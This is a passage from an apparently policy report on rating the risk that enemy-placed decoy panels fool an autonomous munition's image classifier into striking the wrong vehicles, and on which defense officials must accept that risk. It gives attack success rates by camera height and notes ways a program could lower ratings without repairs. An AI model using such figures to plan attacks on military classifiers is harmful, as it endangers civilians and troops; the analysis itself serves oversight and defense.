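Attempted attacks would be hard to count even with good records. Musser and colleagues note that it is often unclear what qualifies as an attack, such as when someone wears sunglasses that make facial recognition harder. An intelligence officer would likewise struggle to tell a panel designed to fool a model from a farmer's striped tarpaulin.

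To show how much the missing number matters, the table applies the simulated decal's success rate at each height to the panel. This is only an illustration, because the decal, unlike the panel, hid vehicles. The table uses the same 25% for the munition's missed aborts, the same assumption that every mistaken strike kills someone, and the sample probability levels in MIL-STD-882E.

| Height of the camera | Chance that the attack works | Chance of a mishap if the enemy tries | Risk level at an attempt rate of 0.05 | Attempt rate needed for Medium |
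|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 69.1% | 0.173 | High | Below about 1 in 170,000 |
| 30 to 40 m | 18.2% | 0.046 | High | Below about 1 in 46,000 |
| 40 to 50 m | 6.7% | 0.017 | Serious | Below about 1 in 17,000 |
| 50 to 63 m | 3.6% | 0.009 | Serious | Below about 1 in 9,000 |

Better data on the second factor could move the panel's risk level between High and Serious. Even in the most favourable row, a Medium rating would require claiming that the enemy will use a panel on fewer than one flight in several thousand, and none of the studies gives a basis for that claim.

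An assessor can defend saying that the attempt rate against this munition is unknown and that the published evidence gives no reason to treat it as negligible. The attack is feasible at short range and takes few resources to attempt, armies routinely try to deceive sensors, and experts expect attempts on AI to increase. Any more precise estimate has to come from intelligence about the particular enemy.

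## How could a probability level be assigned anyway?

The risk matrix has no probability level for "unknown", so the program has to choose a letter even though nobody knows the attempt rate. There are at least five ways to choose one. For the panel, most lead to a High rating, but they differ in how much a repair lowers the rating and how easily a program could lower it without repairing anything.

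### What the standard permits

MIL-STD-882E doesn't prescribe a way to estimate probability. A program without frequency data may use judgement to choose among the verbal descriptions, and a program that uses numbers must document its definitions.

If a military department approves its own version of the definitions or matrix, that version must be "derived from" the standard's tables, which seems to rule out an unrelated scale. A tailored version can apply to a whole organization. For example, the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019) is a standing document that first appeared in 2012. MIL-STD-882E has no rule for hazards that an enemy triggers, but a department could add one through such tailoring.

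Newer proposals for military AI also leave the method open. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which several staff of the Department of Defense's AI office co-wrote, treats adversarial threats as an external cause of risk that developers should consider in their risk assessments. The framework requires developers to use a risk assessment technique but lets them choose which one.

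### Two likelihoods and one letter

Cybersecurity staff already split likelihood into two parts. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) has assessors estimate the likelihood that someone initiates an attack, then the likelihood that the attack causes harm once it has begun, and then combine them. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* uses the example of a website, where the two parts are how often attackers will try to overwhelm it and how likely an attempt is to take it offline. For the munition, the two parts are the attempt rate and the attack-conditional probability.

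NIST uses the same five-step scale for both parts: Very Low (0–4), Low (5–20), Moderate (21–79), High (80–95) and Very High (96–100). It then combines the two ratings in a table. NIST warns that these scores are based on evidence and judgement and are not probabilities in the statistical sense. Reading them as percentages is therefore only an approximation, but it shows how differently the two systems use similar words.

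| Attempt rate | NIST score for initiation | NIST score for harm (10%) | NIST overall likelihood | MIL-STD-882E level and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very High | Low | Moderate | Frequent, High |
| 0.05 | Low | Low | Low | Occasional, High |
| 0.005 | Very Low | Low | Very Low | Remote, Serious |

A cybersecurity team that calls enemy use of a panel "unlikely" may mean a chance of 5% to 20%. A safety engineer might match the word to Remote, which MIL-STD-882E also describes as "unlikely", and rate the risk Serious. But multiplying 5% to 20% by the munition's 10% gives a mishap probability of 0.005 to 0.02, which makes the risk High. NIST's lowest step, 0 to 4%, is also too wide, because attempt rates within it can give a High, Serious or Medium risk with the same 10%.

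The NIST table can also overstate likelihood. It combines a Low score for initiation and a High score for harm into Moderate, although an attack that someone starts at most 20% of the time can't cause harm more often than that. A program would do better to record both numbers, multiply them instead of using the table, and find the matching probability level in its documented definitions.

### Assume the attack happens

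The simplest way to deal with an unknown attempt rate is to set it to 1. The panel then has a 0.10 chance of a mishap, which puts its probability level at Frequent and its risk level at High. This 0.10 is an upper limit on the probability the standard uses, and the program should label it as an upper limit.

This method is appealing because testers can measure everything in it. Nobody can lower the rating by making optimistic assumptions about the enemy, and the rating doesn't go out of date when the enemy learns the attack.

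But as the bioterrorism models showed, assuming that an attack is certain makes almost every weakness look bad. Partial repairs also don't lower the risk level. A filter that stopped nine panels in ten would cut the probability of a mishap to 0.01, which is Probable and still High. To reach Serious, the program would have to bring it below 0.001. If operators still missed one mistaken attack in four, the panel could work in no more than 0.4% of passes, instead of 40%. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 750 passes without a wrong label, and the result would hold only for the patterns the testers tried.

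A High rating doesn't forbid fielding, and the official can rank the High risks by their attack-conditional probabilities, but this works only if the attacks are about equally easy. Suppose doctored training data would cause a mishap on half of all flights, but inserting it would require a spy inside the contractor. The ranking would put that risk above the panel, even though any soldier can prop the panel against a truck.

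### Estimate the attempt rate from intelligence

A program can instead ask intelligence analysts to estimate the attempt rate. They would first fix the period and the kind of mission, since NIST ties any estimate of attack initiation to a time frame. They would then judge the enemy's intent, capability and likely targets, and give a number. NIST also grades threats by how well supported they are, from those that a "somewhat credible source" has described, through those that a trusted source has reported, to those that the organization itself has seen. The official could use a similar grade to judge how far to rely on the analysts' number.

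Once the munition is in use, counts can replace some of the judgement. If officers review recordings of 600 flights and find panels on 12, the attempt rate is 0.02. The chance of a mishap is then 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, which is Occasional, and the risk is High.

If they find no panels, the rate could still be above zero. When an event hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 600 flights this is 0.005, which gives a probability of at most 0.0005, or a Serious rating. A Medium rating needs an attempt rate below 0.00001, which would take about 300,000 flights without a panel to support. In practice, counts can justify High or Serious but not Medium, so an official who sees a Medium rating should ask what other evidence supports it.

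This is the only one of the five methods that uses evidence about the actual enemy, and it distinguishes the panel from attacks that need a spy. But a count can't be used to predict when the enemy will learn the trick, and experts may not predict it much better. The number is also the easiest for a program office to argue down. Having analysts outside the program supply the number and the reports behind it would reduce the second problem but not the first.

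### Rate how hard the attack is

Carmakers also face attackers whose plans they can't know. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, they rate the effort an attack would take instead of its probability. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry by the software vendor itemis, explains that this is because "attackers don't roll dice" but choose the path that takes the least effort.

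*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes the four levels of attack feasibility in ISO/SAE 21434. They range from high, for an attack that takes little effort, through medium and low to very low, for one that takes very high effort. One approved way to find the level uses five factors: the time the attack takes, the expertise it needs, the attacker's knowledge of the component, the window of opportunity and the equipment. In No Magic's engineering software, each factor has a numerical value and the program adds them up. But Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who assess companies against ISO/SAE 21434, point out that the standard only recommends ways to rate feasibility and doesn't fix the exact method.

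The scores below are invented and range from 0 (easiest) to 3 (hardest). A total of 0–3 means high feasibility, 4–7 medium, 8–11 low and 12–15 very low.

| Factor | Panel designed from scratch | Copy of a panel known to work | Doctored training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Expertise | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the classifier | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
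| Total | 6 | 0 | 13 |
| Feasibility | Medium | High | Very low |

The program then has to convert feasibility into a probability letter, and MIL-STD-882E has no conversion for this. If high feasibility becomes Probable, medium Occasional, low Remote and very low Improbable, a panel designed from scratch is 1C, or High. Shifting every letter down one step makes the same panel 1D, or Serious. Neither conversion is more correct. Because feasibility would replace the standard's definition of probability, the program would probably need formal approval, and a reviewer could object that the new scale isn't derived from the standard's tables.

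An attack's feasibility is also different from its likelihood. An easy attack is unlikely if nobody wants to carry it out, and a state may pay for a hard one that it wants badly. *PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) questions whether feasibility models borrowed from information technology suit vehicles. Weapons differ from office networks even more than vehicles do. The feasibility score also leaves out the operator. If better training cut missed aborts from 25% to 5%, the panel's rating wouldn't change, because the panel would be just as easy to put up.

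The method is easier to defend in a war, where one can take the enemy's motive for granted and effort is the main constraint. It also ranks weaknesses sensibly, with the panel well above the doctored data. A change in the score also shows when to reassess a weakness. For example, once one unit has a working panel, others can copy it, and the score drops from 6 to 0.

### Model the enemy's choice

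Feasibility covers what an attack requires but not what the enemy would gain. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, proposed a method that covers both by combining statistical risk analysis with game theory. The analyst works through the decision from the opponent's side and puts a probability distribution on everything unknown about the opponent. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) contrasts this with classical game theory, which assumes each opponent is "hyperlogical". The method partly grew out of the dispute over terrorism risk. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (at DHS)*, Banks draws on his time on a National Academy panel that reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's methods.

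Suppose a mistaken strike is worth 100 points to the enemy. A panel costs either 3 or 10 points, counting materials and the danger to the soldiers who put it up. The enemy believes a panel causes a strike either 1%, 5% or 20% of the time. The analysts don't know the actual cost or which belief the enemy holds, so they treat all six combinations as equally likely. The enemy's net gain from a panel is 100 times the chance it assigns to a strike, minus the panel's cost.

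| Chance of success the enemy believes in | Net gain if a panel costs 3 | Net gain if a panel costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2 | −9 |
| 0.05 | 2 | −5 |
| 0.20 | 17 | 10 |

Using a panel pays in three of the six cases, so an enemy who knows the trick uses it with probability 0.5. If there is one chance in five that the enemy knows it, and an enemy who uses panels would put them beside one vehicle in four, the attempt rate is

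0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.025.

The chance of a mishap is 0.0025, which is Occasional, and the risk is High. A full analysis works the same way but has many more unknowns. In *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019), the defender uses a computer to draw random values for the attacker's beliefs and preferences, find the attacker's best option, and repeat this many times. The estimated probability of an attack is the share of runs in which it is the attacker's best option.

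The model also predicts how the attempt rate responds to a repair, which a number from an expert can't show. If the program adds the filter that stops nine panels in ten and the enemy doesn't find out, the enemy tries as often as before, and the chance of a mishap falls to 0.025 × 0.01 = 0.00025, which is a Serious risk. If the enemy does find out and cuts its estimated chance of success to a tenth, its net gain from trying is negative in all six cases. The model then predicts no attempts, which would make the panel's probability level Improbable and its risk Medium.

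That last result depends heavily on the assumption that the enemy always takes the better option. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) compares this assumption with rules that allow for bias and error. It scales payoffs so that a failed attempt is worth 0 and a successful one 1. Using a panel is then worth the believed chance of success, *a*, and doing nothing is worth *b*, which is 0.03 or 0.10 here, depending on the panel's cost. Under a proportional rule, the enemy acts with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*). Under a multinomial logit rule, the probability is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). The table averages each rule over the six cases.

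| How the enemy chooses | Chance it uses panels, no filter | Chance it uses panels, filter known | Risk level, filter known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better option | 0.50 | 0 | Medium |
| Proportional rule | 0.47 | 0.13 | Serious |
| Multinomial logit | 0.51 | 0.49 | Serious |

Without the filter, the three rules give nearly the same result. With it, the panel's risk is Serious or Medium depending on the rule, which determines whether the user representative has to concur. The logit figure barely moves because the two options differ little in value on this scale. Analysts would normally fit the logit rule to data on real choices, but a program won't have that data for this enemy. It therefore makes sense to use the model to test whether a rating stays the same when the assumptions change. The rating before the repair stays High, but the Medium rating after the repair changes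 with the assumptions.

*Adversarial classification* (2018) applies the method to a problem similar to the munition's, in which an attacker alters an input so that a classifier mislabels it. The model includes the cost of altering the input and the attacker's beliefs about how the classifier will respond. Those beliefs are hard to specify because they depend on what the attacker thinks the defender believes about the attacker, and so on without end. The paper stops after a few steps and spreads the remaining probability evenly, which is reasonable but is another guess.

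Gomez and colleagues offer some evidence that a single guess is often incoherent, which bears on whether a chain of guesses is better than one. In April 2019 they asked 96 people whether a public figure would take some step within 30 days, such as Theresa May calling an election. They also asked how likely the step was to succeed and what chance of success the public figure would demand before acting. About 30% of the direct forecasts conflicted with the same participant's answers about the parts, and nearly 64% of participants contradicted themselves at least once. Asking for the forecast again afterwards removed few of the contradictions.

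This supports asking intelligence analysts about the parts as well as the whole. It doesn't show that the parts are right, and a politician's plans are easier to follow than an enemy unit's. Two members of the team had also helped develop adversarial risk analysis.

### State a range and use the upper end

All the methods so far, except feasibility, produce a single number. NIST suggests that assessors can instead express uncertainty as a range. If the analysts can say only that the attempt rate is between 0.001 and 0.2, the chance of a mishap is between 0.0001 and 0.02. At the lower end, the probability level is Remote and the risk is Serious. At the upper end, which a cautious program would use, the probability level is Probable and the risk is High.

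Even the lower end of the range is a hundred times too high for Medium, so the user representative would have to concur whichever value in the range is correct. The analysts don't need to agree on a single number to settle that question. They still need to determine whether the risk is High or Serious, which depends on whether they can rule out attempt rates of 0.01 or more. A program that wants the lower rating therefore has a reason to pay for intelligence on attempt rates.

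The range can also cover uncertainty about the test conditions. If the enemy puts up panels only in low sun, when the munition's attack-conditional probability is 0.34, the upper end rises to 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.068. This is still Probable, so the uncertainty about lighting doesn't change the rating.

The method needs a rule for where the range ends. Without one, a very nervous analyst could always raise the upper end to 1, which leads back to assuming the attack, and an obliging one could stop just below 0.01. The rule could be the 95% limit used above for flights without a panel, which would give an upper end of 0.005 after 600 such flights. Before fielding there are no flights to count, so the analysts would have to justify the upper end in writing.

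### How the method moves the decision

The final column below shows how rarely the panel would have to work for its risk to become Serious, if operators did no better and the enemy's behaviour didn't change.

| Method | Attempt rate | Chance of a mishap | Rating | Panel success rate needed for Serious (now 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the attack happens | 1 | 0.10 | 1A, High | Below 0.4% |
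| Intelligence (12 panels in 600 flights) | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1C, High | Below 20% |
| Difficulty of the attack | Not used | Not used | 1C or 1D, High or Serious | No set figure |
| Model of the enemy's choice | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 1C, High | Below 16% |
| Range, using the upper end | 0.001 to 0.2 | 0.0001 to 0.02 | 1B, High | Below 2% |

A High risk needs a more senior official's signature than a Serious one, and someone less senior still can sign for a Medium one. For the panel, the choice of method hardly affects who signs today. It matters more for what the program does next. If the program uses intelligence to estimate the likelihood of an attack, halving the panel's success rate to just under 20% would move the decision down a level, so developers have a target they might reach. If the program assumes the attack will happen, developers would need a hundredfold improvement to do the same,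 and a manager could reasonably conclude that retraining isn't worth the money.

Each method also lets a program lower the rating without changing the munition. The program can ask for a more favorable intelligence estimate, choose a conversion from feasibility to probability levels that gives lower levels, or raise the assumed cost of a panel in the payoff model. If the method scores an attack's difficulty, keeping the classifier's design secret also lowers the rating, because the attack gets more points for the knowledge it requires. Secrecy does make an attack harder, but only until the enemy captures a munition, and it doesn't make the panel less effective. If the method assumes the attack will occur, the program can influence the rating only through the test results, though it can still choose which patterns to test.

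Rating every weakness High has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Senior officials have limited time, and an official who receives thirty High risks from one program will study each of them less. Troops may wait longer for a weapon that is safer than the one they already have. Worst, a program has a reason not to look hard for weaknesses if it knows that every one it finds will go to senior officials. The adversarial testing that Directive 3000.09 requires limits this temptation, but the program still has some say in how thorough the testing is.

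A military department could reduce these problems by tailoring the standard slightly. It could keep the matrix, take the probability level from the upper end of a justified range, and require each entry to show both the attempt rate and the chance of a mishap if attempted. The entry for the panel would then read "1B, attempt rate 0.001 to 0.2, chance of a mishap if attempted 0.10." The entry for the doctored training data might show a far lower attempt rate and a far higher chance of a mishap. Both risks might still be High, but the official could see that the panel risk needs work on the classifier and the doctored data risk needs better security at the contractor.

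## Who would have the authority to accept the risk?

A panel rated 1B is a High risk, which an official must accept before troops use the munition. Under MIL-STD-882E, the department's acquisition rules assign that official according to the risk level, so the program's estimate of the attempt rate also determines who must accept the risk.

### Who signs at each level

The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (DoDI 5000.88, 2020) assigns the authority to accept a risk according to its level. The Component Acquisition Executive, the senior official who buys equipment for a military department or another part of the DoD, accepts High risks. The Defense Acquisition Executive, who oversees acquisition for the whole DoD, may do so instead. An official at the level of a program executive officer, who supervises a group of related programs, accepts Serious risks, and the program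 manager accepts Medium and Low ones. The program's lead systems engineer must document each acceptance before the program exposes anyone to the hazard.

The last column applies the sample probability levels to the munition, as before.

| Risk level | Who accepts it | Must the user representative concur? | Attempt rate that gives this level for the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Component or Defense Acquisition Executive | Yes | 0.01 or more |
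| Serious | Program executive officer level | Yes | 0.00001 to under 0.01 |
| Medium | Program manager | No | Under 0.00001 |
| Low | Program manager | No | None, because the hazard is Catastrophic |

In a joint program, the lead component has the authority to accept the risk. If the Army led the munition program and the Marine Corps also bought the weapon, an Army official would accept a Serious or High risk for both. *MIL-STD-882E: ESOH Risk Acceptance Requirements and Scenarios* (Gill, 2012) adds that user representatives from every participating service must concur. It is a contractor's briefing on an earlier instruction with the same three levels. The department is still rewriting its acquisition policies, so a program should check for a later edition of DoDI 5000.88 before relying on the 2020 text.

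All these officials work in acquisition, and none commands troops in combat. The commander whose unit flies the munition can decide not to use it, but can't accept the hazard on the program's behalf. According to Gill, once a system is in the field, formal acceptance stays in the acquisition chain, and the operational side's own risk decision in effect becomes the users' concurrence or refusal.

This arrangement makes sense because acquisition officials control the money for retraining the classifier or adding a filter, and having to sign for a hazard gives them a reason to spend it. They also have most of the relevant evidence about accidents, such as test results and failure records. For the panel, however, the missing number concerns the enemy, and a commander's intelligence staff probably knows more about that than a program office in the United States. The instruction makes an under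 secretary responsible for helping programs use intelligence in engineering, but its paragraph on risk acceptance doesn't mention intelligence.

Some commanders do accept risks rated under the standard. At the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, the centre's commander accepts High risks, and squadron commanders or directors accept those that MIL-STD-882E would call Medium or Low (Air Force, 2026). They don't have to coordinate with anyone outside the centre first, although two higher safety offices must be told within five working days when a High risk is accepted. But these commanders run test facilities, so most of the people and equipment at risk are their own, whereas the panel mainly endangers people outside the program.

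### What the user representative can do

Under the instruction, the user representative takes part in the safety process throughout a system's life but formally concurs only on Serious and High risks. MIL-STD-882E requires the representative to be at a level equivalent to that of the official accepting the risk. For a High risk, this might be a senior general from the command that will use the munition, who would find it much easier to refuse than a junior officer would.

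Gill describes concurrence as a recommendation, so the accepting official can reject a risk that the users were willing to take. The briefing doesn't cover the reverse case, where the users object and the official wants to go ahead. On a plain reading, the users' refusal blocks acceptance, because the instruction requires concurrence before the official decides. An official who wanted to overrule them could cite the word "recommendation", but that word comes from a contractor's slides.

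The representative speaks for the people who will use the munition, but the person most likely to die because of a panel is a truck driver. The representative may well consider the driver's interests if the driver is an American soldier, but no one in the process represents a civilian driver.

A mistaken strike could also cause other harm outside the program. In his letter to the defense secretary, Gallego asked whether adversaries might use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to bases and airspace in allied countries. He also asked how the department balances rapid adoption with preventing manipulation meant to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. If an enemy used panels for this purpose, the strike could damage an alliance that neither the accepting official nor the user representative is responsible for.

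### If the program rates the panel Medium

If analysts estimate the attempt rate at one in a million, the panel is rated 1E, a Medium risk. The program manager can accept that risk without asking the user representative to concur.

Fewer people also have to be told about a Medium risk. The instruction requires program reviews and fielding decisions to address all Serious and High risks. The program manager reports acceptance decisions to the engineers at technical reviews, but the official who decides whether to field the munition might never learn of a Medium risk.

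The program manager's office also produces the rating, so a low enough estimate of the attempt rate moves the decision from a senior executive to the program manager. Flight counts can't realistically support a Medium rating, so anyone outside the office who saw one would have good reason to question it, but the rules don't ensure that anyone will.

A department could use two existing practices to limit this. The instruction provides for independent review teams. The acquisition executive approves their members to keep out the program office's influence, and the teams report critical issues directly to that executive. Their general duties do not require them to check an attempt rate, but an executive could ask them to.

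The other practice comes from the Arnold supplement, where the Air Force notes that people make errors in safety-critical tasks between 0.1% and 10% of the time. The centre therefore doesn't allow a probability level below C when a human action is one of the main measures for reducing a risk. If a munition program followed a similar rule under MIL-STD-882E, the panel would remain a High risk, at 1C or above, as long as the operator was the main safeguard. The rule is crude because it would apply even if no enemy had ever thought of using a panel, but nobody could avoid the senior signature by making an optimistic guess about the enemy.

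### Portfolio acquisition executives

The department has begun to replace program executive officers, who accept Serious risks, with portfolio acquisition executives. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the change in November 2025. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026), a Pentagon news article, quotes him as saying that each new executive will be "the single accountable official for portfolio outcomes". These executives can trade cost, schedule and performance against one another, giving priority to time to field and mission outcomes.

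The Air Force converted its first five portfolios, including weapons, in January 2026 and had executives for all 17 as of 4 July. The Army followed on 1 October with guidance that designates an executive for autonomy, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

None of these announcements reassigns the authority to accept safety risks. A notice from AFACPO, which maintains the Air Force's Modernization Process Model, tells readers of the model to treat the old and new titles as synonyms until policy changes. The notice doesn't mention safety, but it says the Air Force has delegated decision authority to the new executives, with some exceptions. That authority includes the power to approve a program's move from one phase to the next.

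The most natural reading is that the new portfolio executives would accept Serious risks, because DoDI 5000.88 refers to an official at "program executive officer-level" and they now occupy that level. The Component Acquisition Executive would still accept High risks. If the Air Force bought the munition, the portfolio executive for weapons at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida would probably accept a Serious risk. Hegseth's speech promising an end to "months or even years of approval chains" does not�extend that executive's authority to High risks, although a program in a hurry could argue that it does. The speech didn't amend the instruction, and authority over a program's phases is different from authority to accept a hazard.

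Another new official, the portfolio manager for unmanned systems, could take an interest in the munition. The manager reports directly to the leadership of the department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The National Law Review expects the manager's office to remain small and concentrate on strategy and resources, while the military departments carry out most programs. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gives the manager directive authority over some organizations that work on unmanned systems, but not over the operational employment of forces.

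### Speed, accountability and conflict of interest

The argument for faster approval is that delay can also get people killed, because troops without the munition may have to attack launchers in a more dangerous way or leave them free to fire. William Bailey, the Air Force's head of acquisition, argued in its announcement that authority and accountability belong together "at the point of execution".

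Hegseth has already turned this argument into rules for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 in which he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If an approver doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Under a corrected version issued on 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

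The memorandum wouldn't apply to a munition that hunts launchers, but it could apply if the same classifier helped defend a base against drones. Weighing both risks is sensible, but these rules put more pressure on an official who refuses than on one who agrees, and an official under pressure could settle on a lower estimate of the attempt rate. One of the memorandum's limits is that interim approvals require testing that supports "low or manageable risk", according to the department's announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This limit is weaker than it seems for an adversarial weakness, because tests measure what happens when someone puts up a panel, not how often the enemy will.

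The memorandum also requires approvers to use work that another service has already done. If the Army had tested the classifier against panels, the Navy could reuse the 40% figure, but it could not safely reuse the Army's attempt rate, which might be for a different enemy.

Having one accountable executive should make it easier to find out who accepted a risk. But the executive answers for results across a whole portfolio, and a late weapon affects those results sooner than a weakness the enemy hasn't yet found. The executive may also have moved to another post by the time a mistaken strike happens. According to Lopez, General Dale White, who directs the department's critical major weapon systems, told a conference that programs should measure themselves by mission outcomes instead of acquisition outcomes. This could help, since a munition that hits American trucks is failing at its mission,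 but the measure would reflect the weakness only after such strikes had happened and someone had traced them to the panel.

Responsibility for AI is also unclear higher up. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten military AI projects on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials from six of them had identified risks in operational use. The auditors asked the Pentagon to clarify the responsibilities of the office that oversees its AI guidelines. The division that teaches those guidelines had filled only three of ten authorized posts by February, so a program manager who wanted expert advice on the panel might struggle to get it. The report covered only ten of more than 300 projects, so it can't show how common these problems are.

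The conflict of interest existed before the reform. Program executive officers also had schedules to meet, and program managers have always accepted the lesser risks of their own programs. The reform worsens the conflict because the executive who accepts a Serious risk may now also decide whether the program proceeds and is expected to prioritize speed.

Giving someone outside the acquisition chain the authority to accept the risk would create a different problem. That person wouldn't bear the consequences of delay, so they would have little reason to accept any risk, and they couldn't order the repair that would reduce it. It would be better to leave the authority with the acquisition official and have analysts outside the program set the attempt rate used in the risk assessment.

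### The authorizing official

The munition also contains computers and a radio link, so it needs a cybersecurity approval. Under the Risk Management Framework, the department's process for approving computer systems, an authorizing official grants an authority to operate if they decide the remaining cybersecurity risk is acceptable. In September 2025 the department announced a replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which relies more on automation and continuous monitoring. Both deal with cybersecurity risk, and neither gives the authorizing official the authority to accept risk under DoDI 5000.88.

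More rules on AI security are coming. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directed the department to write a policy on the security of its AI systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a joint strategy with baseline AI security practices within 120 days (by 3 October). White House officials review the strategy before publication, so it could exist without being public.

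Such rules may still not cover the panel. The memorandum defines AI security as protecting the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems. An enemy who puts up a panel steals nothing, alters no file and leaves the classifier running. The memorandum's definition of AI incident response is broader and includes performance degradation from adversarial attacks. A mistaken strike could therefore count as an AI incident even if no one had treated the weakness behind it as a security problem.

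The department's newest software rules have a similar focus. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a human has had to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions since 8 September 2026. Reviewers must check this code for vulnerabilities and logical errors. Like the code analysis in MIL-STD-882E, these checks wouldn't reveal the panel.

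Even if the authorizing official accepted the panel's risk, the signature wouldn't satisfy DoDI 5000.88. At an attempt rate of 0.05, the likelihood is Low on NIST's scale, but the risk is High under MIL-STD-882E. The authorizing official could therefore accept the risk in good faith as unlikely, even though only an acquisition executive may accept it under the safety rules.

### The senior review of autonomous weapons

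Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it. The munition fits this definition. The Department of Defense exempts some supervised weapons, mainly those that defend bases, ships and vehicles, but not a munition that searches for launchers.

The munition therefore needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

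Before fielding, the reviewers verify, among other things, that:

- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions;
- developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, inputs and use that could cause failures.

Of the officials who sign, these reviewers are the most likely to have a real discussion of the panel, because they have to consider the enemy. But they don't have to reject a weapon with a known weakness. The directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and it sets no number. The checklist also requires system safety measures without citing MIL-STD-882E, so reviewers could complete it without asking who accepted each hazard. Their approval is in addition to other requirements and doesn't replace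 the acquisition executive's signature.

A program might also avoid the review. The munition is semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt, if an operator has to select every target and the program doesn't intend it to act autonomously in any mode. According to Just Security, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are fielded as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. The munition's program could likewise change the operating instructions without changing the classifier. This might reduce the risk if operators looked carefully at each vehicle. If they mostly confirmed the classifier's label, the panel would work nearly as well as before, and the three senior officials would never review the weakness.

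The pending update of the directive may also change the list of reviewers.

### Weapon-safety boards

The military services also have boards that review weapon safety. *System Safety Engineering*, a web page from the office of the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, lists the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board and the Air Force's Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board, among others. A joint working group brings together weapon-safety specialists from across the services.

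A board could delay the munition or ask for changes. DoDI 5000.88 requires major programs to list the outside safety reviews and approvals they need, but it doesn't include boards among the officials who accept risks. Whether a board would examine the panel depends on the board's members and on what the program submits. Specialists in fuzes and warheads could approve the munition's explosive parts without looking at its classifier.

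### How every official could sign without accepting the panel

Suppose the Air Force is buying the munition, and the safety and cybersecurity teams both receive the test report. It shows that one in ten passes over a vehicle with a panel beside it ends in a mistaken attack.

The safety engineer follows the exclusion reading and treats harm caused by an enemy as a security matter. The engineer records the hazard in the log as "enemy deception, see cybersecurity assessment" and assigns no severity category or probability level. The cybersecurity assessor checks the munition's passwords, encryption, radio link and software updates, none of which the panel affects, and writes "physical deception, covered by system safety". Neither asks the other for a signed acceptance.

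| Official | What the official receives | What the official signs |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizing official | A cybersecurity assessment with no open finding on the panel | An authority to operate |
| Component Acquisition Executive | A list of High risks without the panel, which has no rating | Acceptance of the listed risks |
| Portfolio acquisition executive | A list of Serious risks, also without the panel | Acceptance of the listed risks |
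| Program manager | A list of Medium and Low risks, also without the panel | Acceptance of the listed risks |
| User representative | The lists of Serious and High risks | Concurrence with the listed risks |
| Safety board | Data on the warhead and fuze | Approval of the explosive parts |
| Senior reviewers | Confirmation that safety and cybersecurity measures are in place | Approval to field the munition |

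The munition then destroys a truck with a panel beside it and kills the driver. Investigators find all the required signatures, but none covers the panel. Nobody lied or skipped a step. The senior reviewers might have caught the gap if they had read the test report itself, but a summary from each team would have shown the work as complete.

The program could have prevented this by requiring any hazard log entry that refers to another process to name the official who accepted the risk, the date, and the document that records the acceptance. The safety engineer would then have asked the cybersecurity assessor for these details, and the assessor would have had none to send.

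The program would still need to decide who is responsible when both teams decline. The safety team is the better choice for the panel, because the harm is a death and the safety rules specify who may accept that risk. Poisoned training data may need both signatures, since the cybersecurity team can protect the data and the safety team can rate the harm if that protection fails. The two officials might then disagree about the risk, which could delay the munition, but a disagreement would be easier to notice than a risk nobody had rated.

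The counter-drone memorandum already requires a named owner, a deadline and a way to escalate for every approval that could delay a weapon. A program could apply the same requirement to every known weakness.

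## How long does an acceptance hold, and what has happened to accepted risks?

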